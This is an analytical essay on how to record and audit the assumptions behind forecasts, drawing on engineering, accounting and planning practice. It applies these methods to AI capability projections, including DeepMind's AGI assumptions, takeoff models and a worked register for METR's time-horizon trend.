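The assumption was reasonable for Ariane 4 and had a good record there. A register entry that read "horizontal velocity stays within range" would have made that record seem to apply to Ariane 5 too. Adding "on Ariane 4 trajectories" would have given a reviewer a reason to question the assumption. The inquiry board similarly recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in flight software about the values that equipment supplies and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero also advises extra care over assumptions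 when someone reuses a model. An AI projection should likewise record, next to each growth rate, the tasks, models and dates for which it was measured, so that anyone who applies the rate elsewhere can see that they are assuming it holds there.

A safety case can't include an assumption that its writers don't recognise as one. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown for 30 years. Like the specialists on Iraq's weapons, they didn't recognise this as an assumption. They treated their task as documenting a safe aircraft, and they missed serious hazards.

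### What an auditor can vouch for

Investors and lenders often want someone independent to examine a company's predictions. Accountants do this under ISAE 3400, *The Examination of Prospective Financial Information*, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The standard separates *best-estimate assumptions*, about events that managers expect to happen and actions they expect to take, from *hypothetical assumptions*, about events or actions that they do not necessarily expect.

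In accounting, a *forecast* rests on best-estimate assumptions, while a *projection* rests on hypothetical assumptions or a mixture of the two, so a single hypothetical assumption turns a forecast into a projection. The terms are used in much the same way for AI, except that an accountant's forecast needs no probability. For example, managers who expect each of 20 events to happen can prepare a forecast that assumes all 20 will, even though that is very unlikely.

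A start-up might assume it will win 10% of a market worth £50 million a year and report expected revenue of £5 million. If the managers chose 10% only to show lenders what success would look like, the assumption is hypothetical. The auditor can check the evidence for the size of the market, that the £5 million follows from the two figures, and that the document discloses the 10% and labels it correctly. She only has to be satisfied that the 10% suits the purpose of the document and is not clearly unrealistic, so she does not need evidence that the company will achieve it.

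Her conclusions therefore differ in strength. She can give a direct opinion on whether the managers prepared the figures properly from the assumptions. She normally says only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest the best-estimate assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. She cannot give an opinion on whether the company will achieve the results, and her report must warn that actual results will probably differ, perhaps by a lot.

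The managers remain responsible for the assumptions. They must confirm in writing how they intend the information to be used and that their list of significant assumptions is complete. The auditor signs her own report, and she should refuse the job or withdraw from it if she thinks the assumptions are clearly unrealistic. The standard also limits forecasts to the period for which managers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions, because assumptions become more speculative as the period gets longer.

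Very few AI projections would count as forecasts under these rules. Kwa and colleagues' prediction about month-long tasks is conditional on a premise they did not claim to have established, so an auditor would probably call it a projection. She could confirm the date by rerunning the calculation from their data, but that would not turn the premise into a prediction.

This approach relies heavily on the label "hypothetical", but a newspaper can report the £5 million without it, just as people quote AI dates without their conditions. Managers also have an interest in describing a hope as a best estimate, and the auditor's test, that the estimate is not unreasonable, is easy to pass. Managers confirm that their assumptions are appropriate on a stated date, and the examination includes no later review, so the document stays the same even if circumstances change the following month.

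### Deciding in advance what would break a plan

RAND's Assumption-Based Planning includes a way to notice when an assumption has started to fail, which the auditor's report lacks. James Dewar and colleagues developed the method for the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). Dewar's book of the same name followed in 2002. The method starts with an existing plan and has five steps.

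1. Planners identify the assumptions in the plan that are *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they were false.
2. They pick out those that are *vulnerable*, because some plausible event could make them fail within the plan's lifetime.
3. For each of these they choose *signposts*, events or thresholds that would show that the assumption is becoming more likely to fail.
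4. They look for *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail, or more likely if failure would be welcome.
5. They look for *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

A software company might plan to train 200 junior programmers over five years, on the assumption that AI systems will not take over most junior programming work in that time. This assumption is load-bearing and clearly vulnerable. A signpost might be the first time a large client accepts a project that AI systems completed without junior staff. The company can do little to shape the progress of AI, but it can hedge by hiring 40 programmers a year or by teaching skills that would still be useful if the assumption failed. The plan also assumes that existing clients will keep wanting human programmers, which the company can influence by, for example, signing longer contracts.

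Forecasters need only part of this. Someone who estimates when AI will reach a milestone usually has no plan to protect, so shaping and hedging are up to the people who use the estimate. Signposts are useful to both groups because they let readers check, before the projected date, whether the projection's assumptions still hold.

Planners test an assumption for vulnerability by looking for an event that would break it. This is better than asking how doubtful the assumption seems, because people can often describe such an event even for a premise they firmly believe. But a planner who cannot imagine any way for an assumption to fail, as happened with Iraq's weapons, will classify it as safe and never give it a signpost.

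The method doesn't require a signature, and it uses a signpost instead of a review date. A signpost works only if someone is watching for it and it appears early enough. If the company needs 18 months to change its training programme and the signpost appears a year before the work runs out, the company will learn of the problem six months too late. Planners can also explain a signpost away when it appears, as the CIA analysts did in 1973. A numerical threshold is harder to explain away than a phrase such as "rapid progress", and so is a signpost that someone other than the forecaster has to judge.

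### Scoring how far an assumption depends on the analyst

Environmental scientists worry instead that two competent teams could reach different answers because they made different choices. In *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*, Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2011) propose a way to find those choices. They tested it on indicators from a Dutch environmental outlook, including an estimate of deaths and hospital admissions due to ozone pollution.

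Such an estimate comes from a chain of calculations, from emissions to the concentration of ozone in the air, then to people's exposure, then to their health. Reviewers list the explicit and implicit assumptions at each link and choose the most important. They score each of these on how plausible it is, how many alternatives the analyst had, and whether other experts, and the people affected by the result, would have made the same choice. They also score how much a shortage of time, money or data influenced the choice, and how much the analyst's own views and interests might have.

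An assumption that scores badly on these questions is potentially *value-laden*, meaning it may reflect the person who made it as much as the thing being modelled. A value-laden choice can still be sensible, and often someone has to make one. Reviewers separately judge how much each assumption influences the final result, and those that are both value-laden and influential are the weak links. The scientists can then rerun the analysis with other choices, or at least tell readers which results depend on a choice.

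Kloprogge and colleagues' questions can identify influential choices that a government log would miss. METR's decision to measure time horizons at a 50% success rate is well documented and easy to understand, so an official might well rate it green. But there were many alternatives, including the 80% rate, which makes the horizons much shorter. The questions would therefore identify the 50% rate as a choice that materially affects the date of a milestone, even though it isn't a mistake.

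The method's weakness is that its scores are opinions. Reviewers from one discipline may agree that everyone would make a certain choice because everyone they know does. Scores for influence are also often guesses, unless someone reruns the model. Adding the scores up makes no sense, because a high score for agreement among experts does not cancel out a low one for plausibility. The scores are most useful for starting an argument about a particular assumption. The method does not include an owner's signature or a review date, because it is meant for examining one assessment while scientists can still change it.

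### Columns for a register

None of these records would be enough on its own for an AI projection. A government log has owners and dates but can become outdated between reviews, and Assumption-Based Planning provides a way to detect change but makes nobody responsible for it. The table lists the columns that appear in at least two of the four models, sometimes under other names. The last model combines planning with environmental science.

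| Column | What to enter | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that other entries can refer to | Government: assumption ID. Engineering: item number in National Grid's log |
| Statement | The assumption in plain words, including unstated ones | All four |
| Kind | Number or method; best-estimate or hypothetical | Government: number or method. Finance: best-estimate or hypothetical |
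| Basis | The evidence or reasoning for it | Government: basis and links. Engineering: GSN justification. Finance: support for best-estimate assumptions |
| Value and range | A central figure with low and high alternatives | Government: Ofgem's three values. Finance: disclosed range, where results have one |
| Conditions of use | The setting and period in which the basis applies | Engineering: the setting of a safety case, and the lesson of Ariane 5. Government: lifespan of data and analysis |
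| Dependence | Other assumptions it needs, and results that need it | Government: dependency column. Engineering: position in a GSN diagram |
| Quality | How well the evidence supports it for this use | Government: traffic-light rating. Environmental science: plausibility score |
| Effect on the result | How far the conclusion moves if it is false | Government: impact rating. Finance: attention to sensitive assumptions. Planning: load-bearing test. Environmental science: influence score |
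| Alternatives and bias | Other reasonable choices, and which way this one leans | Engineering: National Grid's bias column. Environmental science: scores for alternatives and the analyst's interests |
| Owner and sign-off | Who made it, and who independently accepted it | Government: analyst and assurer. Engineering: operator and regulator. Finance: managers and auditor |
| Date and next review | When it was last confirmed, and when it expires | Government: review and "sunset" dates. Engineering: periodic review of the safety case. Finance: date on which managers confirm it |
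| Signpost | An event that should reopen the entry early | Planning: signposts. Engineering: material change to the system |
| Response | What to do if it weakens or fails | Planning: shaping and hedging actions. Engineering: National Grid's future steps |

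## Which assumptions current AI capability projections rest on

People who publish AI projections often disclose part of what belongs in these columns, usually the assumption and its basis. Readers have to work out the rest, such as how much the projection would change if the assumption were wrong.

### Google DeepMind's list

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The plan is for a system that would match the top 1% of skilled adults. It requires assumptions about how AGI will arrive, even though it is not a forecast. The paper's summary lists four, each with its consequences for the plan.

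| Assumption | What it means | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No human ceiling | Nothing fundamental stops AI at the level of the best people | People can't supervise such systems alone, so they will need AI to help |
| Timelines | The date is very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Prefer safety measures that developers can quickly add to current methods |
| Acceleration | AI that automates research may speed up its own development | Expect little time to react, and prepare to give AI some of the safety research |
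| Continuity | General abilities will not jump if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually | Test safety measures on each generation of AI, and leave much more powerful systems for later |

The body of the paper adds a fifth assumption, that developers will stay within the current paradigm, which relies on more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. At least two of the other assumptions, continuity and the lack of a ceiling at human-level capability, partly depend on it.

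Some of the evidence against a human ceiling comes from games. The best chess program is rated 3643, while the human record is 2882, so the program should score about 98.8% against the strongest player in history. Shah and colleagues add Go and protein structure prediction, and argue that superhuman ability will spread as AI becomes more general. They also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". Chess shows that there is no universal ceiling, but it is weaker evidence about work such as running a company, where a program can't practise by playing millions of games against itself.

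Shah and colleagues collect conflicting forecasts of AI timelines. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In a 2023 survey, the date was 2047. The paper also cites a study of 95 older predictions in which experts did no better than non-experts. This evidence supports wide uncertainty, but a collection of unreliable forecasts can't show that 2030 in particular is plausible. That claim depends on individual estimates, such as the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 estimate of a 15% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive by 2030. The paper never gives a probability that would count as "plausible".

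The case for acceleration uses an equation from economics that relates the efficiency of software, A, to research effort, I:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant. A higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as software improves, and a higher λ means that extra effort helps more. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then I = cA, and the equation becomes

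dA/dt = θc^λ A^(λ − β + 1)

Economists call λ/β the returns to research. When it is above 1, the exponent is also above 1, and A reaches infinity in finite time. The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimate the ratio at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so runaway growth looks unlikely there, but a true value of 1 is easily possible. The median estimate is above 1 in computer vision and three other fields, though not by a statistically significant margin. The equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes projected growth too fast, but it also assumes that nobody buys more computers, which makes it too slow.

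Opinion is also divided. The economist William Nordhaus thinks very rapid growth is a century or more away, while AI researchers in a survey gave a median 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines can outperform people at everything. Shah and colleagues claim only that acceleration is plausible, and this evidence is enough to support that.

The continuity assumption is that AI progress is continuous relative to inputs such as research effort, not relative to calendar time. If AI systems increased research effort tenfold in a year, abilities could leap within that year without violating the assumption. A register entry that said only "AI progress is continuous" would omit this condition, and someone planning by the calendar might wrongly rule out such a leap.

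The evidence for continuity is better for general ability than for single tasks. One study predicted scores on broad collections of tests to within 20 percentage points when training compute grew tenfold, which is useful but imprecise. On individual tasks, models sometimes improve suddenly. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to above 90%, and the two they describe involved roughly a tenfold increase in compute or more. Some researchers attribute these jumps to pass-or-fail scoring, because scores that give partial credit often rise smoothly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hindsight, as people tend to find the smoother score after seeing the jump. Pass-or-fail scores also matter because users care whether the task succeeded. Many studies keep the software around a model fixed, so they could miss a jump that came from a better way of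 using it.

The fifth assumption comes closest to a complete register entry. Its basis includes a detailed study of whether developers could carry out a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, given limits on power, chips, data and the speed of computation. It has a period of validity, because DeepMind looks only five years ahead. It also has a response to failure. If current methods stop working, the plan fails "relatively gracefully", because dangerous AI becomes less likely. If a new paradigm replaces them, DeepMind would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach.

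The other assumptions have no such response, and a numbered list makes all of them look equally important. But if there is a human ceiling, or if AI arrives late or never accelerates, DeepMind will mostly have prepared for something that didn't happen, whereas if abilities jump, its safety measures may not be ready. A register would show this difference in the column for effect on the result. It would also need probabilities instead of words like "plausible", a named owner for each assumption, an independent person to accept it, a date for the next review, and signposts. Shah and colleagues say they expect to revise their views but don't say what would make them do so.

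### Three disputed questions

DeepMind's list contains one organisation's assumptions. Sarma and colleagues start from disagreements between forecasters and trace them to three questions, which they call cruxes. They also ask what evidence would settle each one.

The *capability* question is whether larger versions of current AI systems, with modest improvements, will be enough for AGI. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect higher scores on familiar tests, so those scores would not settle the question. The test is whether the new systems can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and complete long chains of steps. To judge this, researchers would have to distinguish real generalisation from clever recombination of training data, and they do not yet know how.

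The *diffusion* question is how quickly AGI would transform the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but rapid adoption doesn't necessarily raise productivity. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence of this sort can resolve the dispute. Slow gains today could mean that diffusion will always be slow, or that AI is in a long delay like the one before electricity raised productivity. People may have to wait to see how far regulation, habit and old equipment slow the spread of much more capable systems.

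*Takeoff* concerns how fast abilities would improve once AI matches people at key mental tasks. The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI systems do, but AI companies keep most of those records private. Even a rising share would be ambiguous, because if research is getting harder, companies may need more automation just to maintain the present pace.

A projection may need answers to only some of these questions. "AI systems will do month-long software tasks by 2028" depends on capability, and on takeoff if AI speeds up research before then, but not on diffusion. "AI systems will replace software teams by 2028" depends on diffusion as well.

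Sarma and colleagues also suggest signposts that should lead forecasters to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines, such as AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They count performance that plateaus or stays brittle despite far more compute as evidence against fast progress, but give no similar threshold for it. They also warn against treating signposts as automatic triggers for policy, because policy has changed little even though AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable.

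Their main complaint is that nobody has examined the influential forecasting models properly. They want "red teams" to attack each model's core assumptions and construct cases in which its predictions fail. They also call for published sensitivity analyses, independent attempts to reproduce results, and a shared document that compares the assumptions in different models. The shared document would probably take the least work and be the most useful to an outsider, because it could show when two models give the same date only because both use the same borrowed number.

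The report discloses, unusually, that large language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, but Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and those organisations made the models that drafted the argument. Readers also can't tell which judgments began with a person and which a person accepted from a model, information that a register would record under "owner".

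### When a few parameters decide the answer

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is one of the models that Sarma and colleagues want documented. It uses *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in software. If better methods let developers get the same performance from half the compute, effective compute doubles even without new chips.

Davidson estimates how much effective compute AI would need to do every task, then how much less it would need to do the first 20%. Between those two points, AI does a growing share of the research that improves chips and software. This speeds up the research, so AI can do the remaining tasks sooner. According to Shah and colleagues, the median estimate from Davidson's model is that going from 20% to all tasks takes three years, during which effective compute grows 10,000-fold.

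That growth averages about 22-fold a year. At that pace, a 100-fold gap would take 18 months to cross, and a million-fold gap would take four and a half years. Growth in the model itself wouldn't stay at a constant rate, because research speeds up along the way, but the size of the gap, which nobody has observed, clearly matters a great deal.

The final level of automation can matter even more. Suppose researchers do their tasks one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. If people still have to do tasks that took 10% of the original time, research can go at most ten times faster. If that share is 1%, the limit is 100 times. Assuming that AI can do 99% of research rather than 90% therefore raises the projected maximum speed tenfold.

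Sarma and colleagues conclude that the rate and ceiling of research automation are highly uncertain and "dominate the output" of Davidson's model. The model's many other parameters may make it look better supported than it is, because the well-measured ones affect its forecast less. New data can still change the forecast. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and versions with updated figures give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

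### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) builds on this approach, and anyone can change its parameters on a website. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The model predicts when AI will automate all the coding at a leading AI company, then all its research, and finally when AI will far exceed the best people at almost every mental task.

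The calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. The modellers take METR's trend in time horizons and restate it in terms of effective compute, so that the horizon depends on inputs and not simply on the date.
2. They guess how long a horizon AI would need to replace the company's entire coding staff, a milestone they call Automated Coder. The trend then gives the effective compute required.
3. As effective compute approaches that level, AI does a growing share of the coding, which lets the company run experiments faster. Experiments also use computing power, so faster coding helps less and less.
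4. The model multiplies the rate of experiments by "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The product is research effort.
5. Research effort improves software, which increases effective compute, and the calculation returns to step 3.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement with readers' comments, includes one reader's summary of the last step. If S is software efficiency, R is research effort and C is training compute, then

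dS/dt = S^(1−β) R and effective compute E = C × S

β represents how much harder progress becomes as software improves, as in the equation that Shah and colleagues use. Once AI does all the research, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, even without more computers, if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This requires each doubling of effective compute to bring more than β doublings of taste, which happens in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings.

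The modellers say that only some of the parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, including the horizon required for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo wonders whether one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. One reader called a value of 125 years complete overkill, and one of the modellers, who had chosen a lower value, agreed. Another parameter describes how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, and its 90% range runs from 2 to 201. The team used a survey with 12 responses to check an assumption about how research taste varies between people.

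The shape of the trend is also a judgment. The modellers prefer *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. They argue that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which a steady exponential would never achieve. When Kokotajlo switches to a steady exponential and keeps his other settings, his projected date for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. If he also shortens the doubling time to about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, the date moves back to 2030.

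Even then, the forecasts differ from the model's output. Lifland moves his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data, which the model leaves out. He moves the date by which he is 90% confident from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo mentions private information that points to somewhat earlier dates. Outsiders can't check that information, or work out how much weight he gave it by changing the website's settings.

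### Why the date moved by up to five years

The model's April 2025 predecessor predicted when a *superhuman coder*, a somewhat more demanding milestone, would arrive. With Lifland's median settings, it gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference of about five years between the superexponential forecast and the new one.

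| Change | Delay | New data or modelling? |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about how horizons grow | About 1 year | 0.6 year from data: horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than expected. The rest is unclear |
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | About 2 years | Modelling |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | About 1 year | Unclear: the breakdown doesn't separate new figures from new judgments |
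| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year | Modelling |

On this breakdown, about three of the five years come from changes to the model and 0.6 from new measurements. An outside reader can't assign the other 1.4 years to either. The modellers agree that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. The split is approximate because the changes interact, and their effects could differ if they were applied in a different order. The 0.6-year figure also leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong performance at the 50% success rate, which pointed the other way.

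Part of the two-year change came from correcting an assumption the modellers hadn't noticed. In the April model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency permanently grew twice as fast, which amounts to setting β at zero. If β is above zero, a single doubling of research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily, because each improvement in software makes the next one harder. The modellers write, "We didn't realize this implicit assumption and have now fixed it." They had also overestimated how much AI would help researchers before coding was fully automated. About half of that overestimate came from a bug, and the other half from an optimistic choice of method.

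A register could have caught the assumption about β if someone, most likely an outsider familiar with growth models, had asked what the equation implied about diminishing returns.

On 8 January 2026, the authors corrected an error in their comparison of the two models, which made the new superhuman coder date slightly later and the subsequent stages a little slower. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's own estimate for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030, and they regard such changes as a healthy response to evidence. Personal forecasts can move much less than models do. Lifland had already distrusted the April model enough to put his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, so its five-year revision surprised him less than it would have surprised someone who took the output literally.

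### Adjustable numbers and fixed equations

In a comment included in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader objected to the whole format, finding the number of parameters overwhelming and saying that using the model meant trusting both the people who estimated them and their modelling choices. The reader also could not find all the equations in one place, and was uneasy about the central role of time horizons because their meaning is unclear. A three-year horizon might describe an AI that can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that needs less feedback, and users can change the number without deciding what it measures.

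One of the modellers replied that some parameters matter much more than others, that the team had published a basic sensitivity analysis, and that the five main sliders on the website control the most influential parameters. Checkboxes also let users switch off some features, so users can change part of the model's structure as well as its numbers. The modeller added that time horizons serve only to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and that another method could replace them. The team had wanted to try other methods but ran out of time.

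The reply answers the complaint about the number of parameters fairly well. Editable parameters also helped the same reader notice a connection that a written list of assumptions would probably not have revealed. A setting for the growth of horizons, which should have affected only the first stage, also changed how long the later stages took. The modeller suspected that the later stages slow down whenever they start later, because computing power is growing more slowly by then. To test this, the modeller delayed the Automated Coder until about the end of 2039 in two different ways. Superintelligence followed four years and two months later in both cases, which supported the explanation, although the modeller then thought of a second way the setting might have an effect.

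But the objection about structure mostly stands, and the best evidence for it is the team's own revision. Three of the five years came from changes to how the earlier model worked. A user of the April model could have tried every value of every parameter without discovering that experiments need computing power, because the model had no parameter for it. The December model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which Lifland thinks would speed up the later stages, and it assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Users can disable a feature that the modellers included, but they would have to build another model to add one that was left out. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing independently built models, which tests more than trying a wide range of settings in a single model does.

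### Six types of assumption

The assumptions in these works fall into six types. Sorting them helps a reader notice when a projection has nothing to say about one.

| Type | What the forecaster assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The data mean what they appear to mean | Times for short and long tasks are comparable, though Kokotajlo suspects that more skilled people did the longer ones |
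| Continuation of inputs | The resources behind progress will keep growing | Compute for the largest training runs will keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030 |
| Continuation of returns | More resources will keep producing more ability | Larger training runs will still bring meaningful gains, for which Shah and colleagues claim only "reasonable support" |
| Sufficiency | Reaching a measured level is enough for the ability in question | An AI with a certain time horizon could replace a company's whole coding staff |
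| Feedback | AI will change the speed of its own development, by some amount or not at all | Returns to software research are high enough for growth to accelerate |
| External limits | Nothing outside the model will stop the trend | The United States can supply enough power for data centres that use 1 to 5 gigawatts |

Projections rest on assumptions about investment and algorithmic efficiency as well as chips. The investment assumption is that developers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which Shah and colleagues find plausible because wages make up over half of the world's economic output. The efficiency assumption is that the compute needed for a given level of performance will keep halving about every eight months, as it did for language models between 2012 and 2023.

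A trend plotted against the calendar rests on two assumptions, continuation of inputs and continuation of returns, and a forecaster who extends it may not notice that they are separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that time horizons double with every fourfold increase. Horizons then double about every seven months. If a chip shortage cuts the growth of effective compute to fourfold a year, the doubling time rises to 12 months, even though a fourfold increase in compute still doubles the horizon. Someone who saw only the slower trend might wrongly conclude that current methods had stopped working, when the cause was slower growth in compute.

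## A worked assumption register for one AI projection

METR's trend line is simple enough to extend by hand, which makes it a good subject for a complete register. This section uses the claim that AI systems will reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. A testable version adds a deadline and a judge: "By 30 June 2027, a developer will have released an AI model to which METR gives a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours."

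Kwa and colleagues had two reasons for choosing a month. Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task could write large applications, found start-ups and make scientific discoveries. New employees also need about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a workplace requires. A model with a one-month horizon would still fail about half of the month-long tasks on METR's tests.

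### How METR arrives at a horizon

METR starts by timing people. The original study had 170 tasks. Sixty-six, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take between one and 30 seconds, and 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR leaves out about half of the attempts when it calculates those tasks' lengths.

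AI models then attempt each task several times, and automatic scoring turns each run into a pass or a fail. The horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve crosses 50%, and it averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

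The curve also predicts success at other task lengths. Horizons at an 80% success rate are only about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have about a 12% chance of completing a 167-hour task. The original tasks could not test this prediction because none was longer than 30 hours.

Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Errors shared by all the models leave the slope unchanged, which is more reassuring for a long extrapolation than for a short one. If the target is two doublings away, a starting value that is wrong by a factor of two moves the projected date about as much as a doubling time that is 50% too short.

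### Calculating the date

If a model has a horizon of h hours and horizons double every D days, horizons will reach 167 hours in D × log₂(167/h) days.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.38 doublings. Counting from 1 April 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in late January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, as in METR's January fit to models released since 2024. It would get there in late January 2028 if it doubled every 196.5 days, as in METR's fit to all models since 2019. With a doubling time of 122 days, or four months, it would get there in mid-May 2027.

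The starting value was very uncertain. METR's interval for it ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 122 days, the low end gives a date of September 2027 and the high end gives October 2026. The 16-hour figure was a lower bound, because METR considered measurements above that unreliable with the tasks it had.

Both January fits also predate METR's 3 March 2026 correction of its regularization mistake, so they slightly overstate the growth rate. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file with data up to April, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The whole-series figure is shorter than January's despite the correction, presumably because the newest models are above January's trend line.

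METR published a newer measurement of public models in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand and rounded. If a working week is 40 hours and the count starts on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, 2.06 doublings remain.

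| Doubling time | Source | From 16 hours on 1 April 2026 | From 40 hours on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January fit, models since 2024 | Late January 2027 | Early March 2027 |
| 110 days | November update (3.6 months) | Early April 2027 | Mid-April 2027 |
| 122 days | Four months, a common round figure | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-May 2027 |
| 129 days | Results file, models since 2023 | Mid-June 2027 | Late May 2027 |
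| 188 days | Results file, all models | Late December 2027 | Late September 2027 |
| 196.5 days | January fit, all models | Late January 2028 | Mid-October 2027 |

With a doubling time of 122 days, both starting points give mid-May 2027, because growth from 16 to 40 hours in five months is about one doubling every 117 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because 16 hours was a lower bound and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. The register below uses 40 hours and 122 days, so its central date is mid-May, about six weeks before the deadline. The 3.6-month doubling time would move that date a month earlier.

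### What the date depends on

The start year of the fit mattered far more in 2025 than it does now. Kwa and colleagues put the central date in mid-2029 when they fitted all the models since 2019, while the trend from 2024 onwards pointed to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven leading models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes facing the same choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. If Astra had already reached about 40 hours in September, the long-run trend was much too slow. Only two doublings are now left, so the choice of start year moves the date only between March and October 2027.

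Some of the faster growth may come from how difficulty varies across the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes in March 2023 and o1's at 40 minutes in December 2024. Models crossed the easier range between those dates, so a fit that starts in 2023 probably makes growth look faster than it would on evenly spaced tasks. Above 30 minutes, Fithian's relationship is close to a straight line, which makes extrapolating to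 167 hours more reliable if it holds there.

METR chose an exponential because it fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. A ceiling may still exist, even if the data cannot locate it. Ge and colleagues' more elaborate projection, which flattens after about July 2026, looks worse after the November update. The exact shape matters less over two doublings than it would over ten. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the date would arrive only about five weeks earlier, but a plateau within the next few months would matter much more.

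*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the deeper objection that AI capability has no scale with equal intervals, such as degrees Celsius for temperature, so nobody can establish that AI itself is "improving exponentially". Lewis is probably right, but the projection concerns hours on METR's tests, which people can count. His objection does apply to the conclusion that a model with a 167-hour horizon is ten times as capable as one with a 16-hour horizon.

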